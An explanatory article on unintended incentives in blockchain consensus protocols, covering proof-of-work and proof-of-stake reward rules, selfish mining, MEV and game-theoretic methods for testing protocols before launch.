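# Unintended incentives in blockchain consensus protocols, and how to test for them before launch

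## How a consensus protocol pays its participants, and how the payment can go wrong

A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that many independent computers store, check and extend together, with no bank or company keeping a master copy. The best-known blockchains, Bitcoin and Ethereum, let anyone take part, so their designers cannot rely on contracts or on knowing who the participants are. Instead, participants receive coins for extending the ledger in the agreed way. The consensus protocol is the set of rules by which the computers settle on one version of the ledger, and it includes the payment rules. Participants respond to what the payment rules reward, which may differ from what the designers intended to reward.

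### Blocks, forks and the longest chain

Participants bundle transactions into blocks. Each block also contains a hash of the previous block, a short fingerprint that a standard function computes from the block's data. Changing a single character of the data changes the hash unpredictably. *Deconstructing Blockchains* (Natoli, Yu et al., 2019) describes the result as an append-only list that starts from a "genesis" block at index 0. Altering an old block changes its hash and breaks the link from the next block, so a forger has to redo every later block as well.

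A block producer is a participant who adds blocks to the chain. In Bitcoin, which the pseudonymous Satoshi Nakamoto introduced in the 2008 paper *Bitcoin*, the producers are called miners, and they earn the right to add a block through proof of work. A miner repeatedly hashes the header of a candidate block, changing a spare number each time, until the result falls below a target. The miner can find such a hash only by trial and error. *Block Chain*, a chapter of Bitcoin's developer documentation, gives an example in which the target is 2²⁵⁵. Hash values run up to 2²⁵⁶ − 1, so half of all attempts succeed on average. The real target is far lower. A miner's chance of finding the next block equals its hash share, α, which is its fraction of all the computing power spent on mining.

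If more miners join, blocks come faster, and the protocol corrects for this. Every 2,016 blocks, each node (a computer that stores and checks the chain) compares the time those blocks took with the two weeks they should have taken, and applies the difficulty adjustment:

new difficulty = old difficulty × (two weeks ÷ actual time)

If a set of blocks takes ten days instead of fourteen, the difficulty rises by 40%. A single adjustment can at most quadruple the difficulty or cut it to a quarter.

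Sometimes two miners find a block at nearly the same moment, each building on the same predecessor. The chain then has a fork, and nodes usually keep whichever block reached them first. The next block extends only one branch, and under the longest-chain rule everyone moves to that branch. The longest branch is the one with the most accumulated work, as the tutorial site Learn Me a Bitcoin explains, since blocks mined at a higher difficulty count for more. The losing block becomes an orphaned block, which is valid but outside the accepted chain, so its producer earns nothing for it there. Because of this risk, Bitcoin's rules bar a miner from spending a block's reward until about 100 further blocks have followed. While two branches are equally long, the outcome depends on which one the other miners extend. The tie-breaking share, γ, is the fraction of those miners who extend a deviating miner's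 block in such a tie. A miner with fast network connections can expect a higher γ.

*Undetectable Selfish Mining* (Bahrani and Weinberg, 2023) reduces the protocol to two instructions for miners: attach each new block to a longest chain, and broadcast it immediately. Many papers call this prescribed behaviour "honest", and any other strategy is a deviation.

### Deposits in place of computing power

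Proof of stake requires participants to put up a deposit instead of spending money on computation. On Ethereum, the largest such chain, validators lock up its currency, ether. Time is divided into twelve-second slots, and 32 slots make an epoch. For each slot, the protocol picks one validator at random to propose a block. Every validator also signs one vote per epoch, called an attestation. It names the block the validator sees at the head of the chain and two checkpoints, the source and the target, which are used to finalize older blocks.

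Ethereum calculates validators' rewards from a base reward, which is proportional to the validator's own stake and inversely proportional to the square root of the total stake. If the total stake quadruples, each coin earns half as much. *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, a page of Ethereum's documentation, lists the weights in sixty-fourths of the base reward: 14 for a timely source vote, 26 for the target, 14 for the head, 8 for proposing and 2 for service in a sync committee, a small group with extra signing duties. A validator who misses the source or target vote loses as much as the vote would have earned. One who misses the head vote or a turn to propose forfeits the reward but pays no penalty. A validator who votes correctly and on time gains 54/64 of a base reward, and one who stays silent loses 40/64, a difference of almost one and a half base rewards in every epoch.

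Validators that sign contradictory messages face a heavier penalty called slashing, which destroys part or all of their deposit and expels them. Ethereum's voting rules descend from the design in *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (Buterin and Griffith, 2017), under which a validator must not sign two different votes for the same target height, or a vote whose span from source to target lies inside the span of another of its votes. Anyone holding both signed votes can submit them as proof and collect a small fee.

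These two prohibitions suffice because a checkpoint needs votes from two thirds of the stake. If two conflicting checkpoints both get enough votes, their voters overlap in at least 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3 of the stake, and Buterin and Griffith prove that at least that third must have broken one of the rules. Their design took a violator's whole deposit. Ethereum now burns 0.0078125 ether at once from a lone offender with 32 ether and deducts a little more over the 36 days before removal. On day 18 it adds a "correlation penalty" that grows with the amount of stake slashed around the same time and can reach the entire deposit.

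Slashing punishes only misconduct that can be proved by contradictory signed messages. Other validators can't tell whether a block arrived two seconds late because its producer held it back or because of a slow connection. A validator that sends no messages may be malicious or may have lost power, so the protocol normally just withholds its rewards and imposes modest penalties. If more than four epochs pass without a checkpoint becoming final, an emergency rule called the inactivity leak reduces the deposits of absent validators until those still voting hold more than two thirds of the stake.

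### Where the income comes from

A Bitcoin miner earns new coins and transaction fees for each block. The new coins, called the subsidy, are the larger part; they began at 50 bitcoins per block and halve every 210,000 blocks, so the subsidy is now 3.125. A sender pays a fee by spending coins worth slightly more than the payment, and the difference goes to the miner whose block contains the transaction. Nakamoto expected fees to eventually replace new coins entirely.

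Validators receive newly issued ether for their votes and proposals, plus tips from users. A validator who produces a block can also earn money outside the reward rule by choosing which transactions enter the block and in what order. For example, a producer who sees a large purchase coming can buy first and sell at the higher price. This income is called maximal extractable value (MEV), and it can far exceed the protocol's rewards and penalties. In *The Incentive Layer* on eth2book.info, Benjamin Edgington describes a validator who accepted a slashing of 1 ether in exchange for about $20 million of MEV, which was dishonest under the protocol's rules but financially rational.

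### Why a miner's share matters more than its count

Over a few days, a Bitcoin miner earns nearly in proportion to the number of blocks it finds. Over months, its income depends on its share of the accepted blocks, because the difficulty adjustment holds their total at about 144 a day whatever the miners do. With a subsidy of 3.125 bitcoins per block, the network pays out about 450 new bitcoins a day, and a miner with a share s of the accepted blocks receives 450 × s of them. Finding more blocks increases this income only if it raises s. A miner can also raise s by getting other miners' blocks excluded from the chain.

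Suppose a miner with α = 0.3 finds 30 blocks over some period while the others find 70. If it uses a trick that sacrifices 2 of its own blocks and orphans 12 of the others', the accepted chain gains 28 + 58 = 86 blocks in that period, and the miner at first earns 28 rewards instead of 30. Because the chain is growing too slowly, the next adjustment lowers the difficulty by 14%. Everyone then finds blocks faster, and the chain again gains 100 blocks per period. The miner's share of them is 28/86, or 32.6%, so it now collects 32.6 rewards per period instead of 30, with the same electricity bill.

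Bahrani and Weinberg accordingly define a miner's payoff as the long-run fraction of blocks in the longest chain that the miner created.

### Equilibrium, and effects that arrive late

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per participant, from which nobody gains by switching alone. For a protocol the strategies of interest are the prescribed ones. Write h for the prescribed behaviour and uᵢ(s) for participant i's long-run income when i plays strategy s and everyone else plays h. The protocol is incentive compatible if

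uᵢ(h) ≥ uᵢ(s) for every participant i and every strategy s.

The condition covers only deviations by a single participant. A stricter version also covers coalitions, which matters in practice because miners join pools to share their winnings. Natoli and colleagues report that in February 2019 four pools accounted for more than half of Bitcoin's reported computing power. Whether the condition holds also depends on which payoffs u includes. A validator facing a $20 million MEV opportunity satisfies it if u includes only protocol rewards, but violates it if u also includes MEV.

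Bitcoin's own rule fails the test for a miner with more than half the computing power. Such a miner can ignore every block that others find and extend only its own. Its chain outgrows theirs, so it ends up with every accepted block. Nakamoto argued in the "Incentive" section of the Bitcoin paper that a greedy attacker with that much power "ought to find it more profitable to play by the rules" than to wreck the system that gives the coins their value. This argument addresses open fraud, and it is weaker against a deviation that leaves payments intact and only shifts rewards from one miner to another. For several years most people assumed that no miner with a minority of the power could profit from such a deviation. Bahrani and Weinberg credit Ittay Eyal and Emin Gün Sirer with refuting this. They showed that a miner with more than a third of the power profits from selfish mining, the withholding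 and later release of blocks, even if it loses every tie.

A participant can gain from deviating from the protocol in two ways. A first-order effect comes directly from the reward rule. Suppose a protocol pays 10 coins for any valid block, and filling a block with transactions costs its producer 1 coin in computing. A producer who publishes empty blocks keeps 10 coins per block instead of 9.

A second-order effect comes from how the protocol or other participants respond to an action. Suppose a protocol raises the pay per vote whenever turnout drops, to draw voters back. A large participant who leaves rivals' votes out of its blocks gives up the small fees for including them, so the omission looks unprofitable under the reward rule alone. But once turnout has fallen, the participant's own votes earn the higher rate, which may more than make up for the lost fees.

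A deviation from the protocol that loses the attacker money can still matter if it is a cheap way to harm others. The griefing ratio is the loss the attacker inflicts on others divided by the attacker's own loss. An attacker who loses 1 coin to make rivals lose 5 has a griefing ratio of 5.

### The conduct to look for

A block producer can withhold a finished block to orphan other producers' work. It can publish late to include valuable transactions that arrive while it waits, which leaves validators less time to check the block and vote on it. A Bitcoin miner can also publish an empty block, because the protocol requires only the transaction that pays the miner. In ordinary times, fees are the miner's only reason to include more.

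Miners may also be tempted to build on a block without verifying it, because verification takes time they would rather spend finding the next block. The longer verification takes, the stronger the temptation. In *BIP 54*, a Bitcoin Improvement Proposal, Poinsot and Corallo (2024) warn that miners can craft blocks that are slow to process and use them against competitors. Antoine Poinsot reports in Bitcoin Magazine's *The Core Issue* that an ordinary block takes around a hundred milliseconds to validate, while one crafted to be slow takes more than ten minutes on a high-end computer and up to ten hours on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap machine popular with node operators. BIP 54 would limit the signature checks a transaction can trigger, cutting the worst-case validation time by a factor of 40.

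The remaining type is exclusion, in which a producer or group of producers keeps other participants' blocks or votes off the chain, so those participants lose the rewards for them.

### Rules on a live chain are hard to change

No one has the authority to fix a flaw in a blockchain's payment scheme, as a company could fix its own, because each node enforces the rules in its own software. A hard fork, in which some nodes adopt rules that allow blocks the others reject, can split the chain permanently. A soft fork only tightens the rules, so nodes with old software still accept blocks made under the new ones, and the chain stays whole if most of the computing power backs the change. Bitcoin's later soft forks have typically waited until miners with 75% or 95% of the computing power signalled readiness. Miners therefore have a large say over repairs, including repairs to flaws they profit from.

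One such flaw is in the difficulty adjustment. The 2,016-block periods do not overlap, so a majority of miners can set the timestamps in their blocks to make each new period appear to start before the last one ended. Blocks then appear to be coming slowly, and the protocol lowers the difficulty. Poinsot and Corallo calculate that this "timewarp" could bring the difficulty to its minimum within 38 days. Poinsot thinks a milder abuse is more likely, in which miners quadruple the rate of blocks and take new coins that would have gone to later miners, perhaps with the support of short-sighted users who like the lower fees.

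The fix is a small rule that the first block of a period can't have a timestamp more than two hours earlier than the previous block's. Matt Corallo proposed a package of such fixes in 2019. Part of the delay since then came from an objection to the original fix for slow blocks, which would have disabled some obscure operations in old transactions that someone's money might have depended on. The revised proposal avoids this, and it combines four fixes because every soft fork takes a fixed amount of coordination. In 2026 Poinsot was still presenting it to users. Bitcoin Optech's *Consensus cleanup soft fork* lists among that year's developments a draft for a new test network, testnet5, that would apply the rules from block 1. A new chain can include the same fix from the start without having to persuade existing users.

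Another proposal, BIP 110, a temporary limit on non-financial data in transactions, fared badly when its supporters went ahead without the miners. Luke Dashjr, one of its proponents, writes in *Draft BIP* that nearly all miners deliberately produced blocks that broke its rules when its mandatory phase began on 8 August 2026. The supporters' chain stalled, and they later moved to a different proof-of-work algorithm by hard fork. A small breakaway chain inherits a difficulty set for the whole network, so with 1% of the computing power it would need 200 weeks to reach its first difficulty adjustment. Faridi (2026), in *Bitcoin Improvement Proposal*, points to a further risk, the lack of replay protection, which lets a payment made on one branch also go through on the other without the sender's consent.

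Ethereum's developers change its rules more readily, through scheduled hard forks, but the dates can change. The next upgrade, Glamsterdam, would build into the protocol a separation between the validator who proposes a block and the specialist who assembles its contents. *Glamsterdam Enshrines Proposer-Builder Separation* (Chowdhary, 2026) gave 26 October as its activation date on the Hoodi test network. By late November, the developers had settled on 15 December for Hoodi and had no date for the main network, according to *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (EconoTimes, 2026).

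## Write the protocol down as a game

Bad incentives are easiest to deal with on paper, because the rules of a running chain are hard to change. The evaluator describes the protocol as a game by stating who the players are, what they can do, what they know, when their messages arrive and what they earn. The evaluator then picks a standard that the prescribed behaviour must meet. A poor choice at any of these steps can leave a real deviation out of the analysis, and later proofs based on that analysis will not cover it.

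*PREStO* (Leonardos, Reijsbergen and Piliouras, 2019) offers a general template. The state of the network consists of the blocks each node knows, the block it is trying to extend, the transactions waiting in its memory, and its resources, such as computing power or stake. A strategy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and waiting counts as an action. A participant's payoff is its average income per unit of time over the long run. Under the paper's definition, a protocol is incentive compatible if the equilibrium condition holds for this average from every starting state, including the middle of a fork. The definition assumes that everyone else follows the protocol, that all participants maximise their payoffs, and that the evaluator knows those payoffs.

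### Players

Azouvi and Hicks (2019) explain in *SoK*, a survey of work between security and game theory, that a security proof should hold against an adversary who wants to break the system, whatever success is worth to them. Game theory instead assumes players who weigh gains against costs. Security proofs for blockchains usually divide participants into honest ones and "Byzantine" ones, who may behave arbitrarily, and require the honest ones to control enough of the resources. This division alone can't show whether the honest majority would earn more by deviating, but an evaluator who assumes that everyone maximises income will miss an attacker willing to lose money.

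Pavloff (2024), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to the Study of Blockchain's Robustness*, applied both approaches to Ethereum. Pavloff first treated validators as honest or Byzantine, found attacks on the chain's guarantees, and showed that the inactivity leak keeps the chain moving during network disruptions but makes its finalized blocks less safe. Pavloff also modeled validators as rational and identified conditions under which they might deviate from the protocol to earn more.

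The evaluator also has to decide how finely to divide the players. Lightning, a payment network built on Bitcoin, gives the recipient of a payment a limited time, typically 144 blocks, to claim the money on the chain before the sender can take it back. A dishonest sender can therefore offer miners a bribe to leave the claim out until time runs out. Avarikioti, Fuchsbauer and colleagues (2025), in *A Composable Game-Theoretic Framework for Blockchains*, calculate how large the bribe must be. Suppose two miners each hold 49% of the computing power, and many tiny miners share the other 2%. The tiny miners don't expect to find another block soon, so they take whatever fee is on offer now.

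A large miner who passes over the claim collects the bribe only if no tiny miner finds any of the next 143 blocks, which has a probability of 0.98¹⁴³, or 5.6%. It must then find the paying block itself, with a probability of 49%. The combined probability is about 2.7%, so the bribe must be roughly 36 times the fee on the claim. If the tiny miners hold only 0.5% of the hash power, about 4 times the fee is enough. If the evaluator leaves them out, just over twice the fee is enough, however long the deadline is.

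### Actions and information

In Bitcoin, the core actions are creating and passing on blocks and transactions. If checking a block is automatic in the model, designers cannot use it to discover that miners gain by skipping the check. Leonardos and colleagues suggest making validation a separate action that uses computing power, and including joining and leaving a mining pool as actions.

The list should include choices that the rules permit as well as violations. *Incentives in Security Protocols* (Azouvi, Hicks and Murdoch) illustrates this with EMV, the standard behind most smart-card payments. To save money, banks issued cards that could not produce digital signatures, and criminals could clone them. Shops skipped the PIN check to save time, and payment networks approved some foreign payments without asking the issuing bank. EMV allowed all of these choices. The industry limited the damage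 by charging less for secure transactions and making the party that had lowered security pay for the fraud. However, EMV's messages don't show which party made which decision, so disputes over liability can be hard to settle. A blockchain has the same limitation, since its payment rules can reward or punish only what the protocol can observe.

An evaluator can also give players too much information. In the template from Leonardos and colleagues, a player's strategy depends on the state of the whole network. Taken literally, this lets a miner react to blocks that a rival is still hiding. A realistic strategy depends only on what the player has seen.

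It also matters who knows which participants will produce the next blocks. In Bitcoin nobody knows, in Ethereum everyone knows for a short period ahead, and in Algorand and Cardano, two other proof-of-stake chains, each validator knows only its own turns. Avarikioti and colleagues found that this affects bribery. If tiny miners hold 2% of the power and the deadline is at least 139 blocks, bribery is no more likely to succeed on Bitcoin than on an equivalent chain with a public schedule, whatever the size of the bribe.

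### Timing

The simplest assumption is a synchronous network, in which every message arrives before the next slot begins. Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias use it in *Blockchain Nash Dynamics and the Pursuit of Compliance* to analyse a proof-of-stake chain that picks one leader per slot and pays a fixed reward per block. They find that following the protocol is almost exactly an equilibrium as long as nobody holds half of the stake.

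The result fails if the network loses messages. Suppose each message independently has a 10% chance of being lost. A leader who signs one block gets paid 90% of the time. A leader who signs two different blocks for the same slot gets paid 99% of the time, because only one has to arrive. If signing the second block costs less than 9% of the payment, the leader earns more on average by signing it, but the two blocks contradict each other, and contradictory blocks can split the chain.

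This happened on a Cardano test network that paid real rewards. In December 2019 its connections were unstable and forks began to form. Operators ran several copies of their nodes to lose fewer messages and extend every fork. The copies did not coordinate, so they prolonged the existing forks and created new ones. Karakostas and colleagues also show that the incentive remains on a perfect network if the protocol sometimes picks two leaders for one slot, because an extra block improves a leader's chance of beating the competing block. Proof-of-work miners are not limited to one block per slot, so they do better to build their blocks one after another.

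### Payoffs

Whether a deviation is profitable can depend on what the evaluator counts. Suppose a proof-of-stake chain has one leader per slot, a leader schedule that everyone knows in advance, and the longest-chain rule. The chain pays 10 coins for each accepted block, and producing a block costs 1 coin.

Karakostas and colleagues describe a deviation on such a chain that they call selfish signing. Suppose rivals fill slots 4 and 5, and one validator leads slots 6, 7 and 8. The validator builds its three blocks on block 3 instead of block 5. Its branch then has three blocks after block 3 while the rivals' branch has two, so everyone moves to the longer branch and the rivals' blocks become orphans. The validator loses no blocks of its own, since it would have produced three anyway. The paper's lower bound is about 6 orphaned rival blocks per 100 slots for a validator with 30% of the stake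 who does this at every opportunity.

Suppose also that one of the orphaned blocks contained the validator's payment of 50 coins for goods it has already received. The validator can now spend those coins again.

| Payoff over 100 slots | Following the protocol | Selfish signing | Does it gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 300 coins | 300 coins | No |
| Reward minus cost | 270 coins | 270 coins | No |
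| Share of accepted blocks | 30/100 = 30% | 30/94 = 31.9% | Yes |
| Reward minus cost, plus outside gain | 270 coins | 320 coins | Yes |

Whether to measure a block producer's payoff by absolute reward or by share of rewards depends on the protocol. In Bitcoin, share is the better guide to long-run income because the difficulty adjusts to make up for orphaned blocks. Karakostas and colleagues find that Bitcoin is very nearly an equilibrium if miners care about their absolute reward and the difficulty stays fixed. It is not an equilibrium if miners care about their share, because selfish mining can increase it. On a chain with fixed slots, new blocks do not replace orphaned ones, so a larger share brings in more coins only if the protocol divides a fixed pot among producers. It does still give the deviator a larger fraction of the newly issued coins.

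Including costs in the payoff can also reverse the answer. In 2022 Algorand paid its users 0.00012 Algos a week for every Algo they held, whether or not they ran a node that helped to produce blocks. Someone with 100,000 Algos received 12 a week either way, as long as enough others kept their nodes on. Switching off the node therefore didn't raise the holder's reward, but it did raise reward minus cost, by the whole expense of running the node. For comparison, a production-grade Cardano node cost about $180 a month at the time. Free riding like this is harder under proof of work, because a miner's computing power is visible only when the miner uses it.

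Gains outside the chain are the hardest to bound, but a deposit can offset some of them. Suppose a merchant on a proof-of-stake chain waits for 30 blocks before handing over goods, and a quarter of slots are empty, so the wait lasts 40 slots. To reverse the payment, a buyer needs a private branch of 30 blocks. The buyer can sign blocks for the 10 empty slots without punishment if they led those slots and deliberately left them empty. The other 20 blocks must go in slots where the buyer has already signed a block, and signing twice for the same slot is punishable. If each double signing costs the buyer a deposit of 15 coins and a reward of 10, the attack costs 500 coins. A merchant selling something worth more than that should wait longer.

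Some motives are not financial. Tor, a network that hides its users' identities, had about 6,000 servers and 4 million users in January 2018, although it did not pay the people who ran the servers. Azouvi and colleagues warn that adding payments to such a system could backfire. They cite Gneezy and Rustichini's experiment at a nursery that began fining parents who collected their children late. Parents came even later, and they did not return to their old habits when the fines ended. Azouvi and Hicks explain in their survey that the parents had come to see the fine as the price of extra childcare. The Ethereum validator who accepted slashing to collect $20 million of MEV also treated a penalty as a price.

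### Standards

The usual standard is an approximate Nash equilibrium, which adds a small margin, ε, to the equilibrium condition:

uᵢ(s) ≤ uᵢ(h) + ε for every participant i and every strategy s.

The margin ε allows for gains too small to be worth the trouble. An evaluator who sets it too high will approve a protocol with a real flaw, so ε needs to be in the same units as the payoff and cover the same period.

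Equilibrium analysis has weaknesses beyond its limit to one deviator at a time. Azouvi and colleagues point out that the usual guarantee that an equilibrium exists applies to games with a finite number of actions, while a miner can build alternative chains or publish blocks at any moment. An equilibrium may also not be unique. The survey by Azouvi and Hicks describes early work in which Kroll and colleagues showed that following Bitcoin's rules is one of infinitely many equilibria, including one in which all miners agree to change a rule. The model Kroll and colleagues used did not capture selfish mining.

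An equilibrium doesn't make a protocol good, either. Avarikioti and colleagues note that a protocol that destroys half of everyone's funds could still be incentive compatible, because incentive compatibility only concerns what people do once they have joined.

#### Coalitions and faults

A stronger standard, (k,t)-robustness, combines two conditions:

- **Resilience:** no coalition C of up to k players can raise its total income by deviating together. If s is the coalition's joint strategy, then Σuᵢ(s) ≤ Σuᵢ(h), summing over the members of C. (Using the total assumes that members can share their winnings.)
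- **Immunity:** if up to t players do anything at all, no other player is worse off than if everyone had followed the protocol.

One person can run many blockchain accounts, so it makes more sense to measure both groups by their share of stake or computing power than by their number. Immunity is a very demanding condition. When the Bitcoin miner with 30% of the computing power sacrifices 2 of its own blocks to orphan 12 of its rivals', the rivals' share of accepted blocks falls from 70% to 67.4%. A miner who did this out of spite, or because of a software bug, would do the same harm, so Bitcoin is not immune to a faulty miner of that size. Azouvi and Hicks also cite a proof by Clement and colleagues that no protocol can be (k,t)-robust if any node may crash and communication is both necessary and costly. Cryptocurrency designers often avoid this result by treating communication as free. Evaluators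 can also prove weaker versions of both conditions, which a later section covers.

Aiyer and colleagues introduced the BAR model, which has three types of player: Byzantine, altruistic (those who follow the rules whatever their incentives) and rational. A rational player assumes that the Byzantine players will do their worst. Protocols can meet one of two targets. The stricter target requires the protocol to be secure and following its rules to be the best choice for rational players. The looser target requires only that the system's guarantees hold for the rational and altruistic players.

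Knowing that some players are irrational can change what the rational ones do, sometimes for the better. For example, if everyone is rational, some people will skip a vaccination and rely on others to get it. Those people have more reason to get vaccinated if they expect some others to refuse no matter what.

#### Designer against attacker

Garay and colleagues proposed rational protocol design, a game with two players. The designer publishes a protocol, and the attacker then chooses an efficient program to attack it. The protocol is "attack-payoff secure" if the attacker's best program earns no more than following the rules would. A designer can rank drafts of a protocol by how much the best attack on each one earns.

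Badertscher, Garay and colleagues used this approach to explain why Bitcoin works in practice, relying on miners' self-interest instead of assuming an honest majority. Azouvi and Hicks criticise it for leaving out irrational attackers, whose motives are often unknown in security. The approach also uses "incentive compatible" in a different sense, meaning that participants do better by joining than by staying out. This is worth testing separately, because a protocol can satisfy the equilibrium condition and still attract nobody.

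#### Compliance

Designers often care less about whether anyone deviates than about whether anyone deviates in a dangerous way. Karakostas and colleagues turn this into a test called compliance. The evaluator first names an infraction, X, such as signing contradictory blocks or failing to take part. The test then goes as follows:

1. Start with everyone following the protocol.
2. Let one player switch to its best available strategy, provided that this raises its payoff by more than ε.
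3. From the resulting situation, let any player do the same, and repeat.
4. Collect every situation that such moves can reach, including the starting point. The authors call this set the cone.

The protocol is (ε, X)-compliant if nobody commits X anywhere in the cone. A protocol is provably an ε-Nash equilibrium exactly when it is compliant for every possible X, so it can be compliant for one infraction without being an equilibrium. For example, a proof-of-stake chain with one leader per slot that pays by stake alone gives validators no reason to sign contradictory blocks, but does give them a reason to switch off their nodes. It is compliant for the first infraction but not the second, so the designer knows which incentive to repair.

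The test has two weaknesses. First, its result depends on the evaluator's list of infractions. If the list contains only producing contradictory blocks and being absent, withholding a block counts as compliant, so selfish mining passes. Second, the cone follows only best responses, so it leaves out a profitable infraction if some harmless deviation is more profitable. A real participant who hadn't found the better option might well commit that infraction.

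### The boundary of the game

The evaluator must also decide how much of the world outside the protocol to include. Avarikioti and colleagues split a blockchain into three games played in sequence. In the application game, users of a service such as an exchange make choices that produce transactions, each with a fee and a posting time. The network game determines which miners learn about which transactions. In the blockchain game, miners put the transactions in order. A separate function then uses the final order to calculate what everyone holds, and so what everyone earned. Because the connections between the games are fixed, an evaluator can replace Bitcoin's way of choosing block producers with Ethereum's without rewriting the application game.

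In one of their cases, a user places an order on an exchange to buy an asset for up to 100 coins when the price is 80, and attaches a fee of 1 coin. In a model of the consensus layer alone, the miner's best move is to include the order and collect the fee. Once the model includes the exchange, the miner can buy the asset first at 80, let the user's order go through at 100, and then sell at 100. This sandwich attack, a form of MEV, earns the miner 21 coins instead of 1, so every rational miner does it, and the user loses the 20 coins that the trade should have been worth.

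In an extension of the model, the user chooses which miners receive the order. This doesn't help if all the miners are rational, because each of them would exploit it. It helps only if the user can send the order to one miner who is known to include orders without exploiting them. The order then takes longer to be included, and the model leaves out this delay. If the trusted miner has 10% of the computing power, the user waits ten blocks on average.

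Combining games can also expose coalitions. For example, a Lightning payment may pass from Alice to Bob to Charlie to Dave, with each link releasing its money when someone reveals a secret. Charlie earns a small fee for forwarding the payment. If Bob and Dave collude, Dave can give the secret directly to Bob, who uses it to collect from Alice. Charlie believes the payment failed, and the colluders keep his fee. Analyzing each link separately would not reveal this collusion.

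Evaluators can sometimes analyse applications separately. Avarikioti and colleagues prove that two incentive-compatible applications remain so when they run side by side, provided that choices in the first don't affect the second and that each participant's income is the sum of its incomes from the two. Applications that share prices or secrets fail the first requirement. The framework's games run strictly in sequence, so users can't react to what has already appeared on the chain. Avarikioti and colleagues also assume that miners have a single best response to any set of transactions, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. Finding a profitable deviation in such a model is a good reason to change the design, but finding none is weaker evidence that the protocol is safe.

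## Test whether withholding blocks pays

Bitcoin ran for almost five years before anyone published a full analysis of what a miner could gain by withholding blocks. Bitcoin's security argument was about races between branches. Nakamoto argued in the Bitcoin paper's abstract that as long as attackers do not control a majority of the computing power, the other nodes will generate the longest chain and outpace them.

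That argument covers an attacker who tries to rewrite the ledger, but not a miner who only wants a larger share of the rewards. *Majority Is Not Enough* (Eyal and Sirer, 2013) works out what such a miner can earn by selfish mining. The 2018 journal version describes an earlier forum discussion of a cruder plan, the "Mining Cartel Attack", in which a cartel publishes two blocks for every block the other miners publish. The forum users briefly noted simulation results but gave no analysis.

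A miner who finds a block decides when the others learn of it. Until then, they spend electricity extending a chain that is already out of date. According to *Technical Perspective*, a commentary on the paper, Bitcoin's design implicitly assumed instead that all miners have the same view of the chain.

### The strategy, lead by lead

Eyal and Sirer consider a pool with hash share α that mines on a private branch while everyone else follows the protocol. The pool's lead is how many blocks longer its branch is than the public chain. The pool's action depends only on its lead and on who finds the next block. The pool finds it with probability α, and the others find it with probability 1 − α. In state 0′, two public branches of one block each are tied, and one of them is the pool's.

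| Lead | Who finds the next block | What the pool does | Result | New lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Others | Accepts their block | Others earn one block | 0 |
| 0 | Pool | Hides its block | Undecided | 1 |
| 1 | Pool | Hides its block | Undecided | 2 |
| 1 | Others | Releases its hidden block | Tie | 0′ |
| 0′ | Pool | Releases the new block at once | Others lose one block | 0 |
| 0′ | Others, on the pool's block | Accepts the new block | Others lose one block | 0 |
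| 0′ | Others, on their own block | Accepts the new block | Pool loses one block | 0 |
| 2 | Others | Releases all its hidden blocks | Others lose one block | 0 |
| 2 or more | Pool | Hides its block | Undecided | Up by 1 |
| 3 or more | Others | Releases its oldest hidden block | Others lose one block | Down by 1 |

Suppose the public chain ends at block 100, and the pool finds blocks 101 and 102 and hides both. When the other miners find their own block 101, the pool releases its two blocks. The pool's branch is now longer, so everyone who follows the protocol switches to it and abandons the other miners' block. The reward rule pays nothing for withholding, so the pool gains indirectly, because the others follow the longest-chain rule.

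When the pool leads by three or more blocks, it can release just one each time the others find a block, and the others' block will end up orphaned. At a lead of two, it has to release everything when the others find a block, because one more block from them would produce a tie.

The pool risks losing a hidden block only when it leads by one. If it loses every tie (γ = 0), it keeps that block only if it finds at least one of the next two blocks. With α = 0.3, it finds neither 0.7² = 49% of the time and loses the hidden block.

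### What the pool earns

To turn these moves into income, Eyal and Sirer calculate how often the system is in each state. Over the long run it enters each state as often as it leaves it. For example, the system reaches a lead of 1 only when the pool finds a block at a lead of 0, so p₁ = αp₀. Similar equations for the other states give:

p₀ = (1 − 2α) / (1 − 4α² + 2α³)

p₀′ = (1 − α)p₁

pₖ = (α / (1 − α))ᵏ⁻¹ × p₁, for k ≥ 2

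With α = 0.3, the pool has no hidden blocks and no tie 57.6% of the time. It has a lead of one 17.3% of the time, a tie 12.1%, a lead of two 7.4% and a longer lead 5.6%.

The next step is to count the accepted blocks that each side earns, on average, per block found:

r(pool) = [2α + γ(1 − α)]p₀′ + 2(1 − α)p₂ + (1 − α)(p₃ + p₄ + …)

r(others) = (1 − α)p₀ + (2 − γ)(1 − α)p₀′

The pool earns two blocks when it breaks a tie itself and one when another miner extends its block. It also earns two blocks when it cashes in a lead of two, and one each time it runs down a longer lead. Dividing r(pool) by the sum of the two gives the pool's share of accepted blocks, R:

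R = [α(1 − α)²(4α + γ(1 − 2α)) − α³] / [1 − α(1 + (2 − α)α)]

The 2013 paper has a misprint in the transitions out of the tie. The probability that the others extend their own block is (1 − γ)(1 − α), as in the journal version. Eyal and Sirer simulated 1,000 miners with equal mining power, a fraction α of them in the pool, and the results matched the formula.

For a pool that loses every tie, the formula gives these results per 100 blocks found:

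| Pool's hash share | Pool finds | Pool keeps | Others find | Others keep | Pool's share of accepted blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 30 | 21.5 | 70 | 57.3 | 27.3% (a loss) |
| 1/3 | 33.3 | 25.5 | 66.7 | 51.0 | 33.3% (break-even) |
| 0.35 | 35 | 27.6 | 65 | 47.6 | 36.7% (a gain) |

Both sides lose blocks in every row. Withholding pays if the pool loses a smaller fraction of its blocks than the others lose of theirs. At α = 0.30 the pool loses 28% of its blocks and the others lose 18%. At α = 0.35 the pool loses 21% and the others lose 27%.

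Solving R > α gives the range in which the strategy is profitable:

(1 − γ) / (3 − 2γ) < α < 1/2

The threshold is 1/3 if the pool loses every tie (γ = 0) and 1/4 if half of the other miners choose its block (γ = 1/2). It is zero if they all do (γ = 1), because hiding a block then carries no risk. Eyal and Sirer describe how a pool could raise γ by adding many nodes that don't mine. These nodes listen for a rival's new block and spread the pool's block instead of the rival's.

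In 2013 the two researchers argued that γ was close to 1 in practice. The journal version says only that Bitcoin has no measure to guarantee a low γ. An evaluator who doesn't know γ should therefore report the threshold across the whole range of γ.

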